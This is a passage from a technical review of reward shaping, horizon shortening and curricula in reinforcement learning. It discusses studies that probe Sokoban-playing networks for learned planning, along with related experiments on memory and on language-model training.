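R(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

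where R(s, a) is the expected original reward and E averages over the possible next states. This is 0 for a best action and negative for any other, so the reward for a single step now reflects all the long-term consequences of taking it.

Take a corridor with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on reaching the goal. At a distance of d squares, V* is 0.9^(d−1), and at the goal it is 0 because no reward remains. A step towards the goal from d = 2 or more pays 0.9 × 0.9^(d−2) − 0.9^(d−1) = 0, and the last step pays 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A step away pays

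0.9 × 0.9^d − 0.9^(d−1) = −0.19 × 0.9^(d−1).

| Distance d | V* | Original reward, towards / away | Shaped reward, towards / away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / −0.190 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.171 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.125 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.026 |

With the shaped reward, a learner that considers only the next step can choose the right direction on every square by comparing two immediate rewards, whereas the original reward gives it no basis for choosing until it is next to the goal. By Wiewiora's equivalence, an unshaped Q-learner whose table starts at V* has the same advantage. It needs to try the wrong direction only once on each square, because its estimate for that direction then falls while its estimate for the right one stays the same.

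Much rougher potentials can also work. In a straight corridor, minus the distance to the goal ranks the two directions correctly. Ng and colleagues used such a potential on a grid where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, so they divided the distance by 0.8 to estimate the number of moves needed. In another version, the system had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential there, in Klassen's summary, was −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t, where n is the number of flags already collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. With two flags collected and t = 40, it is −20. The designer can calculate this without searching through routes, but has to know which flags matter and in what order.

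### Measuring how far ahead the learner must look

The corridor shows that two rewards with the same best policy can require very different amounts of lookahead from the learner. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the reward horizon. A task has a reward horizon of H if, from any state the best policy visits, looking H steps ahead is enough to identify the best first action. The difference in reward must also be large enough, relative to chance variation, for a learner to detect it in a reasonable number of trials. The corridor's original reward has a reward horizon as long as the corridor, while shaping with V* reduces it to 1.

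Laud and DeJong designed a simple algorithm that tries every policy of length H in each state it needs to learn about. Its learning time does not depend on the total number of states but grows exponentially with H. With four possible moves and no randomness, the algorithm compares 4 sequences for H = 1, 1,024 for H = 5 and over a billion for H = 15.

They then tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They used a shaping reward they already knew to be good, and gave it after every action or gave its average after every 5 or 15 actions. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 episodes respectively, and after 7,000 without shaping. Longer intervals slowed learning, but a fifteenfold increase only roughly tripled the number of episodes needed. The exponential growth applies to an algorithm that tries everything,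 which Q-learning doesn't do.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) define another measure, the subjective discount, in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. It is the lowest value to which a developer could reduce the discount factor γ from its true value, with the reward still producing the target policy at every value along the way. They computed it for several rewards on a chain of 60 states with a true discount of 0.95, where the system starts at one end and has to reach the other. In the table below, the horizon is 1/(1 − discount), a common rough conversion into steps.

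| Reward | Subjective discount | Rough horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | 0.925 | 13 |
| −1 per step and +1 at the goal | 0.924 | 13 |
| The same, but −0.7 at every third state | about 0.95 | 20 |
| The same, but with rewards at every third state that rise towards the goal | 0.823 | 6 |
| A separately chosen reward for every state | 0.213 | 1.3 |

More frequent rewards did not always help. The constant bonus at every third state made learning slower than having no intermediate bonus, while the rising bonuses made it much faster. A different reward for every state, which Sowerby and colleagues chose so that right and wrong actions had almost equal value, performed much worse than the one in the last row. A low subjective discount usually predicted fast learning, but on a small grid they found that learning was fastest at an intermediate discount, not the lowest possible one.

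### Shortening the horizon on purpose

A reward that makes one step of lookahead sufficient doesn't by itself make a learning algorithm use only one step. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore change the discount as well. Their method starts with a heuristic h(s), which here means a guess at V*(s), and a number λ between 0 and 1. The learner trains with

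reward r + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)] and discount λγ.

At λ = 0 the learner compares only immediate rewards, each of which includes the heuristic's guess about the next state. At λ = 1 the rewards no longer include the guess, and the learner faces the original task. Cheng and colleagues raise λ during training, so the learner relies on the heuristic early and on its own experience later.

A smaller λ makes the problem easier but makes errors in h more harmful. If h is a best policy's true value, a short horizon causes no loss. If h is off by at most ε, ignoring any constant offset, Cheng and colleagues bound the loss from using h by ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9, this bound is about 30ε at λ = 0.5 and 100ε at λ = 0.

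The most important property of the heuristic h is that it ranks states correctly. In one ten-state example, the best policy always moves right. Halving the discount factor without a heuristic produced a short-sighted policy that performed badly. Using that policy's own values as the heuristic did not help. Using the values of a policy that moved at random fixed the problem, even though the random policy earned less from the starting state than the short-sighted one, because its values followed the same trend as V*.

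Cheng and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping alone need not speed up learning, because the algorithm keeps the original discount and still estimates each action's effects over the full horizon. This holds even in their ideal case, Φ = V*. They tested the argument with a standard algorithm on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm received a reward of −1 per step until it reached its goal, and the heuristic was based on the remaining distance. The algorithm did poorly with both the original reward and potential-based shaping, but learned much faster when the heuristic was also used to shorten the horizon. Overall, potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping.

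That comparison probably understates what potential-based shaping can do. Cheng and colleagues note that shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which the algorithm is very sensitive, and they had tuned the algorithm's settings on the original rewards. They tuned the schedule for λ separately. Laud and DeJong report that Ng and colleagues observed faster learning with potential-based shaping in their grid experiments. Still, the robot results are a good reason not to infer from the mathematics of V* that a shaped learner will take the shortcut.

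### When the immediate reward is enough

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) extends the idea to tasks in which the system sees only part of the environment and must remember what it has seen. In the theorem, titled "Dense rewards need no lookahead", the memory is represented as a reward machine, which is a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them and for giving reward.

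The theorem requires the reward to be structurally dense and potentially dense. A reward is structurally dense if at least one reward machine gives every policy the correct expected return, and every machine that does so also remembers everything needed to predict the next observation and reward. It is potentially dense if no potential added to it could improve the return of the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward. If both conditions hold, the greedy policy is optimal among all policies that act on the history of observations.

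The proof uses V* again. Structural density turns the task into an ordinary one whose states are pairs of an observation and a memory state. In that task, adding V* as a potential makes the greedy policy optimal. Potential density rules out any improvement from adding V*, so the greedy policy must already be optimal without it.

This also shows how much the theorem depends on the second condition. Once the memory is adequate, V* is always available as a potential, so a reward is potentially dense exactly when the greedy policy is already optimal. The theorem helps classify tasks, but it does not establish that the intermediate rewards developers usually add will meet the second condition.

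Malegaonkar and colleagues show how easily a reward can make the greedy policy, which maximizes immediate reward, suboptimal. In one task, a system sees ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse order, and a mistake ends the episode. The greedy policy is optimal if each correct symbol gives a reward of 0.1 immediately, but not if all the rewards arrive when the episode ends. In that case, after three correct symbols, a mistake gives 0.3 immediately and a fourth correct symbol gives nothing yet, so the greedy policy makes the mistake. In another task, the system can look at a cue before choosing between two branches, but looking gives no reward by itself. With γ = 0.99, the greedy policy has an expected return of about 0.62, compared with 0.98 for a policy that always looks first.

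As Malegaonkar and colleagues point out, the theorem describes the best policy, not whether training will find it. In their experiments, two of the five kinds of network with memory almost never learned to repeat the ten symbols, even when they received a reward immediately after each correct symbol.

### What the policy still has to compute

Like the penalty for a trapped box, a reward shaped with V* arrives only after the action. This doesn't matter in the corridor, where the rule "move towards the goal" always picks the action with the better reward, but it does in a hard Sokoban position. Suppose ten more moves would solve the puzzle and γ is 0.99, so that V* is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. With Φ = V*, a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable immediately receives a shaping reward of about −0.91 and a correct move receives 0, but in a new layout the policy must still work out which pushes make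 the puzzle unsolvable.

The invariance theorem implies that the best policies are the same with and without shaping, so the function from positions to correct moves is also the same. If a network of a given size can compute that function accurately in new layouts only by simulating pushes, it still needs to simulate them under the shaped reward. If rules about corners and walls are enough, they were also enough without shaping, although the learner might have taken much longer to find them.

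Shaping with V* does change the kind of learning problem the network faces. Laud and DeJong compare learning a policy to solving a set of classification problems, one for each state, in which the feedback on each answer is late and ambiguous. Shaping with V* removes the delay and most of the ambiguity. The network must still classify moves as good or bad in positions it has not seen. None of the theorems shows whether it will do this with rules or with search. Training can now refine rules quickly, but it also immediately rewards better predictions of a push's effects, which search can use.

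Supplying V* for a Sokoban layout requires first solving it from every relevant position, which usually takes a search program or a great deal of prior experience. Sowerby and colleagues' method for designing rewards takes the target policy as an input, so only someone who already has the solution can use it. Cheng and colleagues estimated h for most of their robot tasks from the performance of policies saved during earlier training. They also observe that planning researchers usually get heuristics by solving a relaxed version of the problem. In each case, much of the reward's information about later outcomes comes from a designer, another program or earlier trial and error.

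A useful potential sometimes takes much less effort to find, as the random policy in the ten-state example shows. Random movement there reaches the better end often enough to show which states are closer to it. In a hard Sokoban puzzle, random play almost never succeeds from any position, so its values would barely distinguish solvable positions from unsolvable ones. Useful potentials are therefore easiest to find in tasks where planning helps least.

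When the potential is imperfect, its effect on search depends on whether the developer also shortens the horizon. Suppose the corridor's goal lies behind a wall, the learner is five squares from the goal, and the way round the wall begins with a step away from the goal. The developer uses 0.9^(d−1) as the potential, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal. Potential-based shaping penalises the step away, but with the full horizon the penalty cancels out later, so a policy that looks far enough ahead to find the way round still earns more than one that doesn't. If the developer instead uses the same function as Cheng and colleagues' heuristic with λ = 0, pushing against the wall gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.59, and stepping away gives only 0.53. Training then favours the policy that stays at the wall, and looking further ahead than the designer did earns no extra reward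 until λ rises.

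## Agents that learned to plan under shaped rewards

The mathematics of shaping doesn't determine what a neural network will learn from a shaped reward. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, where researchers have trained networks with intermediate rewards and then looked inside them for plans. Most of this work concerns one design, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained on 900,000 different levels in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each level has a playable area of 8 by 8 squares and a limit of 120 steps. The agent is model-free, meaning its developers gave it neither a model of the game's rules nor a planning algorithm, so if it plans, it learned to do so during training.

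The network is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its best-known version has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, so every square has its own set of numbers. The network updates all three layers three times before each move and carries the memory over to the next move. This lets it work on a problem over several rounds of computation, as most search procedures do.

### A reward that counts boxes

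Guez and colleagues gave the agent 10 for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, and they subtracted 0.01 at every step. The box rewards are almost potential-based. If n(s) is the number of boxes on targets in state s, a step from s to s′ earns n(s′) − n(s), which is the potential-based form with Φ = n and no discounting. But the agent trained with a discount factor of 0.97, and for that discount the box reward splits into two parts:

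n(s′) − n(s) = [0.97n(s′) − n(s)] + 0.03n(s′).

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping. The rest is a bonus of 0.03 per step for each box on a target, which favours placing boxes early. The player also keeps the credit for a partial solution when time runs out, because nothing resets the potential to 0.

These departures can change which policy is best. Suppose a hasty player gets three boxes onto targets on moves 5, 10 and 15, traps the fourth, and then waits for the time limit. After discounting and step penalties, the hasty player's return is about 2.0. A careful player who solves the same level on move 80 gets only about 1.0, assuming for simplicity that all four box rewards arrive on the last move. With exact potential-based shaping, the hasty player would get −0.3 and the careful one 0.6.

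Such cases are probably uncommon. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a median solution length of 30 steps in the training levels. A careful player who finishes on move 30 earns about 5.6, far more than the hasty player, so solving the puzzle is still the best way to earn reward on most levels.

### Finding plans inside the network

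Guez and colleagues looked for planning in the agent's behaviour. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. When they made it stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, although it had learned nothing new. A planner would be expected to improve with extra computation, but a network could conceivably benefit from it without forming plans.

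Bush and colleagues therefore trained a DRC for 250 million steps, with a similar setup, and examined its memory with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet it was far more accurate than a probe given the board itself. The network had evidently computed much of its future route.

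The predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes over successive rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, it first formed a short route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one.

A probe might detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues altered the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then changed the network's memory so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. As a control, they made changes of similar size using random probes. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

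| Layer altered | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of the controls for the agent's route had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points at the last layer, so the size of the trained probes' advantage over them there is uncertain. But the trained probes redirected the agent almost every time, which is hard to explain unless the network acts on these representations.

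These levels were specially built, and the agent is harder to redirect in ordinary ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed a box's planned direction on difficult standard levels, the agent made the intended move 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious deadlock. Changes that would have trapped a box seemed less likely to work, which suggests that other parts of the network's memory still counteracted the altered plan.

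Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes decoded its plans, the more extra levels it solved when given five additional steps of computation. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because many abilities improve together during training, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

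### Plans that outlast the discount

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC for two billion steps, with the same box rewards and discount factor but a larger penalty of 0.1 per step. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, so the plans reached well beyond the rough horizon of 33 steps implied by the discount factor of 0.97. Rewards past that horizon still count. At a distance of 50 steps, the reward of 10 for solving the level is worth about 2.2, more than twice an immediate box reward.

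The agent also sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, a habit that Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. A four-step loop incurs 0.4 in penalties and delays every later reward by four steps, which reduces the value of each by about 11%. Training should eliminate the habit unless the loops make the agent noticeably more likely to solve the level.

The loops appear to give the network time to plan. Most began in the first five steps, before the agent had done anything irreversible. On a 100-point accuracy score, the plans averaged 51 at the start of a loop and 68 at comparable moments outside loops. The plans improved by 0.96 points per step during a loop, compared with 0.60 otherwise. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait six steps before acting, about three-quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also retrained agents with the option of standing still for a smaller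 penalty than moving, and these agents replaced many of their loops with waiting.

Some loops were probably accidents. Still, pacing is the closest these studies come to direct evidence of selection pressure toward planning under a shaped reward, because training preserved a behaviour that reduces reward immediately but helps later by producing a better plan.

Most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grew slightly and levelled off on hard levels, but slowly declined on medium levels after about 200 million steps. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network got better at deciding when to think. Planning came early in this run, though we can't tell whether it came earlier than it would have if only solving the level were rewarded.

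### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method the same network uses. The network's memory has 96 grids of numbers, 59 of which represent routes. For example, a high number on a square in one of these grids means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what the 59 route grids had stored from the previous step reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route grids reduced it by 41.3%.

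The network begins by marking squares next to boxes and targets. It then extends each mark to the next square in the same direction, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker connections extend a route around corners, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so an alternative can emerge. If two routes would push the same box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

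The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points, so the method is not specific to one training run. The connections that extend a route also encode how a move changes a box's position. The network therefore learned part of a model of the game, even though nobody trained it to predict the next position.

It is less clear whether this counts as search. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a separate value for each plan. In the 2025 paper, they describe the strength of a route as something like a value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. They also claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer. But the strengths do not reflect the discount or the step penalty. The network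 usually prefers shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

The network evaluates alternative moves, discards some because of where they lead, and acts on what remains. This is search in the sense of decision-time planning, though its method of evaluation is crude. The claim about mesa-optimization is also reasonable if it means only that the network searches for routes using a standard slightly different from the training reward. This does not imply that the network has a general goal it would pursue outside Sokoban.

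### Why the box reward did not make planning unnecessary

Suppose one target is in the top left corner, and a box stands against the top wall just to the right of it. The player needs to push this box further right along the wall, which is only possible from the corner. If the player first pushes another box up into the corner, they earn a reward of 1, but the box beside it can never move again and the level becomes unsolvable.

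A bad push can therefore earn the same immediate reward as a good one. If the right order of pushes would solve the level 25 steps later, the mistake loses about 4.7 from the final reward alone, while putting the corner box in place four steps sooner gains only about 0.11. A policy that detects the trap earns much more under the shaped reward, so training still favours whatever computation detects it.

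The agent's mistakes fit this explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the agent solved only when given six extra thinking steps. Without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one level, it pushed one box towards a target in a way that blocked another, but with the extra steps it used a different order and solved the level. But the discount also encourages haste, and no experiment separates its effect from that of the box reward.

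The box reward contains very little foresight. A program can calculate it by counting boxes, without knowing whether the level is still solvable, so the network did not get its plans from someone who had already solved the puzzles. The Sokoban results therefore show that intermediate rewards do not always remove the pressure to plan. They are much weaker evidence about rewards with foresight built in, such as a penalty for every push that makes the level unsolvable.

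### Changing the reward to test memory

Malegaonkar and colleagues compared different rewards on the same networks, but they were studying memory instead of planning. In their MysteryPath task, an invisible path crosses a grid to a visible goal, and a step off the path sends the system back to the start. The path stays the same throughout each episode, so the system has to discover the safe squares by trial and error and remember them each time it starts over.

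They trained five kinds of network with memory and one without, for 20 million steps and with ten random starting points each. In one version, the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. A second version added 0.1 for each step of new progress along the path, which a system can earn reliably only if it remembers the earlier part. A third instead added a tiny reward for returning to squares it already knew. These are the average success rates:

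| Network | Goal reward only | With reward for progress | With uninformative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Rewarding progress helped every network with a memory but not the one without. Malegaonkar and colleagues also designed an uninformative reward to arrive as often as the progress reward, and it made every network worse. They conclude that what a network can learn from a reward matters more than how often the reward arrives. In their symbol-recall task, frequency alone made almost no difference. The GRU, for example, succeeded 91% of the time when rewarded after each correct symbol and 90% when it received the same total reward at the end.

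The MysteryPath comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of information about the path, because each uninformative reward was also 128 times smaller than a progress reward. The progress reward may also have helped partly by leading the networks to the goal more often. A separate bonus for visiting unfamiliar positions, which contained no information about the path, raised RetNet's success from 0.16 to 0.56 without any progress reward.

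The experiment shows that intermediate rewards can help a network acquire an ability that the task requires, instead of making the ability unnecessary. Something similar could happen with planning if the rewarded steps depend on lookahead. But the argument that help removes the pressure to plan depends on networks being able to replace lookahead with something else. Learned rules can replace it in many Sokoban positions, whereas nothing can replace memory in MysteryPath. The experiment also measured only success, so it provides no evidence about how the networks stored the path.

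### The missing comparison

The evidence for learned planning comes mostly from networks whose design is well suited to planning. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and its repeated updates let it extend a route in stages. Guez and colleagues also trained Sokoban agents using recurrent networks without a board-shaped memory. The largest solved 74% of ordinary test levels, compared with the DRC's 99%, and a smaller one gained no comparable benefit from extra thinking time. The reward alone was evidently not enough to produce the behaviour that suggested planning.

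Planning may not require recurrence, though. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, which keeps no memory between moves, and their probe could predict its future box moves about as well as it predicted the DRC's. The ResNet had to recompute its plan at every step, and it solved 59% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with the DRC's 77%. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, and in a DRC that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. Other researchers have found signs of lookahead in a chess network.

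Nearly all the detailed evidence still comes from one family of puzzles, which researchers chose because mistakes are often irreversible and planning is valuable. This evidence is a poor guide to tasks in which a player can easily undo a bad move. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The more serious gap is that none of these five papers varies how often the reward arrives and then looks for plans inside the network. The closest is the experiment that reduced the penalty for waiting to think but kept the box rewards. We therefore know that a network can learn to plan with these rewards, but not whether they made its planning stronger or weaker, or made it appear sooner or later.

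A direct test would train the same network on the same levels, once with the box rewards and once with only the reward for solving the level. A third run with exactly potential-based box rewards would help separate the effect of easier learning from the effect of changing the best policy. Researchers could apply the same probes and interventions to all three networks throughout training. They would need to compare networks with equal success rates as well as equal amounts of training, since a network that solves nothing has no successful routes for a probe to predict.

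The agent trained without box rewards might learn nothing, but the variety of levels could help it. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on larger sets did. They attribute this to a natural curriculum in the larger sets, where success on easier levels prepares the network for harder ones.

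## Curricula: postponing the full task or building up to it

With a curriculum, developers can deliberately arrange the kind of easy-to-hard progression that large sets of Sokoban levels provide by chance. A curriculum usually ends with the full task, but it could do more than postpone the pressure to plan, because the earlier stages change the network that is then trained on that task. Those stages could make search easier to learn, or they could make the network good enough without search that adding it would improve performance only slightly.

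### Four ways to build up to a long task

The most familiar curriculum puts easier tasks first. The developer ranks tasks by some measure of difficulty, such as the number of boxes in a Sokoban level, and trains a network on the easiest ones until its success rate passes a threshold. The same network then trains on the next-easiest tasks.

A backward curriculum keeps the same task but changes where each attempt starts. The developer first starts the policy one move from the solution, then two moves, and so on back to the true starting position. Suppose the 20-move puzzle has only one solution. One move from the end, a random choice among four actions succeeds once in 4 tries on average. Two moves from the end, the policy has already learned the last move, so it again has only one move to find. The 20 stages take about 80 tries, whereas random play from the true start would take about 1.1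 trillion.

The size of the steps matters enormously. If each stage adds m unknown moves, the expected number of tries is (20/m) × 4^m.

| Unknown moves added per stage | Stages | Expected tries in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 10 | 160 |
| 5 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 2 | about 2.1 million |
| 20 | 1 | about 1.1 trillion |

These figures assume that the policy learns a move from one success and never forgets it. If it makes each learned move correctly just 95% of the time, the one-move schedule still needs only about 136 tries.

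Someone has to provide the starting points, for example by taking them from a recorded solution. In Sokoban, the developer can also begin with every box on a target and pull the boxes away, which always leaves a solvable position because the player can push them back. For language models, the developer can supply the beginning of a solution and let the model finish it. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent methods of this kind, POPE and PrefixRL.

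With a single layout, a policy trained on a backward curriculum memorises 20 moves and does no search. If the layouts vary, the policy has to find a move that leads to a position it can already solve. It could do this by using rules about the current position or by predicting the next position.

A developer can also keep the tasks and starting points the same and lengthen the horizon during training. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of OpenAI Five, its system for the team strategy game Dota 2, reports that the discount factor rose from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. OpenAI Five made about 7.5 decisions per second, so a reward five minutes away initially counted for about 1% of an immediate one, and later for about 51%. This increased the incentive to make sacrifices that paid off minutes later. The system also received rewards for intermediate events such as kills, so it could learn even while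 its horizon was short. Cheng and colleagues' heuristic-guided method lengthens the horizon in a similar way.

Finally, the developer can phase out the help, starting training with intermediate rewards at full weight and lowering that weight until only final success counts. These kinds of curriculum often overlap, since a chain of five problems is both harder and longer than a single problem.

### Chaining short problems into long ones

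Because long training problems are expensive to produce, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, build them out of short ones, which are plentiful. They link school mathematics questions from a collection called GSM8K so that each answer supplies a number for the next question. In one of their examples, a babysitter earns $10. The next question concerns a wallet that costs ten times as much, and the answer, $5, becomes the number of pages in a letter. The last question asks how many pages the letter-writer produces in a year. The model receives all the questions at once and is rewarded only if its last answer is right.

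Motwani and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters for 200 steps on single problems, then for 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five, with 200 examples of each length. They compared this schedule with three alternatives that used the same amount of computation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved at each length.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
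|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Lengths one to five in order | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Getting better at single problems hardly helped with long chains. The untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it would have solved about 69% of chains of two if its errors were independent, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues infer that chains require further skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. The schedule also meant that the model started each stage with a higher success rate. After training on chains of up to three, it solved 15.6% of chains of four, compared with 6.7% before any training.

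Motwani and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. If each of H steps initially succeeds with a probability well below 1, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with H when training at full length. With the schedule, that number grows only in proportion to H, as it does with a reward for every correct step. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier stages and that the skill needed at each depth has its own parameters.

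The model trained on the random mixture finished far below its starting point on chains of two, even though the mixture contained the same short chains. A lack of signal alone should have left its performance roughly unchanged, so something in that run probably made the model worse. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the value of strict ordering.

*h1* is also more about long reasoning than planning, because the questions come in the order the model has to solve them and there is no route to choose. The gains extended to problems without this structure, with accuracy rising from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 22.9% to 47.1% on propositional-logic puzzles. Some of these problems may reward trying several approaches, but higher accuracy doesn't show that the model did so.

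### Fading out the intermediate rewards

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicRL*, train robots on tasks that consist of several subtasks. A separate network estimates the robot's progress. If the task has K subtasks and the robot has reached level c out of B on subtask z, the potential is

Φ = (z − 1 + c/B)/K.

The robot receives the usual shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), multiplied by a weight that falls linearly over part of the training.

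Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had first learned from demonstrations. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the robots succeeded 78.2% of the time with only the final reward and 81.8% with persistent shaping. They also developed a way of assigning credit that makes failure in a later subtask count less against earlier successes. With that method, the success rate was 87.8% with only the final reward, 89.0% with persistent shaping and 89.6% with shaping that faded out. They conclude that shaping speeds up early learning, but persistent shaping may dilute the signal from final success and draw the policy towards local gains.

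This is weak evidence for dilution. Zhang and colleagues describe 50 trials on each of the benchmark's ten tasks. If these figures come from the same number of trials, fading beat persistent shaping by three trials out of 500, which could easily be chance. They also report no result for fading with PPO.

A better reason to take the worry seriously is that *AtomicRL* leaves out the shaping reward on the last step, even when time runs out. The added rewards therefore no longer cancel, and the robot keeps the potential it has accumulated. A robot that completes three of four subtasks and then stalls keeps a bonus of 0.75 times the shaping weight, before discounting. This could favour a cautious policy that reliably completes most of the task over a riskier one that finishes more often. The distortion disappears if the shaping weight falls to zero.

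### When the full task returns

A curriculum can reduce the pressure to learn search, rather than only delay it, if a network reaches the last stage with less to gain from search than one trained on the full task from the start. For example, if the earlier stages have taught the network rules that solve nine levels in ten, search can add little, however long the task is.

A policy-gradient learner may miss even a large gain, because it learns only from the actions it tries. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a toy case in which an inferior action starts out more likely than a better one and the learner samples two actions per update. If the better action had a probability of 1%, about 98% of the early updates would not include it, and training could strengthen the inferior action in the meantime. If a solution's initial probability is zero, outcome-based training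 cannot create it, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out.

This obstacle applies most directly to language models that search by writing out alternatives, since a model has to write them before training can reward them. A network doesn't sample its internal computation from a list of options, so for search inside the network, the question is whether training can turn a network full of heuristics into one that searches.

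The network may also become less able to change, which is called loss of plasticity. A related term is primacy bias, a reinforcement-learning agent's tendency to overfit to its early experience, which hinders later learning. *AltNet* (2025) treats the two as aspects of one phenomenon and says its precise cause is unknown. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), some affected networks can no longer fit new training data, while others generalise poorly to new inputs. Poor generalisation would especially harm learned search, whose main advantage over memorised responses is in unfamiliar positions.

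*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) reports that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training for agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks. If curricula follow the same pattern, the network would lose most of its plasticity during the easy stages, which could make the full task harder to learn. In the most challenging noisy settings, however, unstable value estimates did more damage than plasticity loss.

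The damage probably also depends on how abruptly the curriculum changes. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained networks on a series of supervised tasks, such as matching images to random labels. They either switched tasks suddenly or blended each task into the next, for instance by replacing a growing share of the old examples with new ones. Gradual change substantially reduced the loss of plasticity. Liu and Mou argue that a sudden switch can trap the network in a poor solution, whereas a gradual change moves the good solution a little at a time, so gradient descent can follow it.

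Following a slowly moving solution could both help and hinder learned search. The network stays good at its tasks, but it may keep refining the same heuristics when a quite different algorithm would do better. This is a conjecture, since Liu and Mou studied neither reinforcement learning nor planning.

Loss of plasticity need not be permanent. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore many of the conditions in which networks learn useful features early in training. If a network shows no sign of planning at the end of a curriculum, it may have lost plasticity, or search may give no advantage on the full task. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by restoring the network's plasticity and continuing to train it on the full task.

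### Easy examples as a route to search

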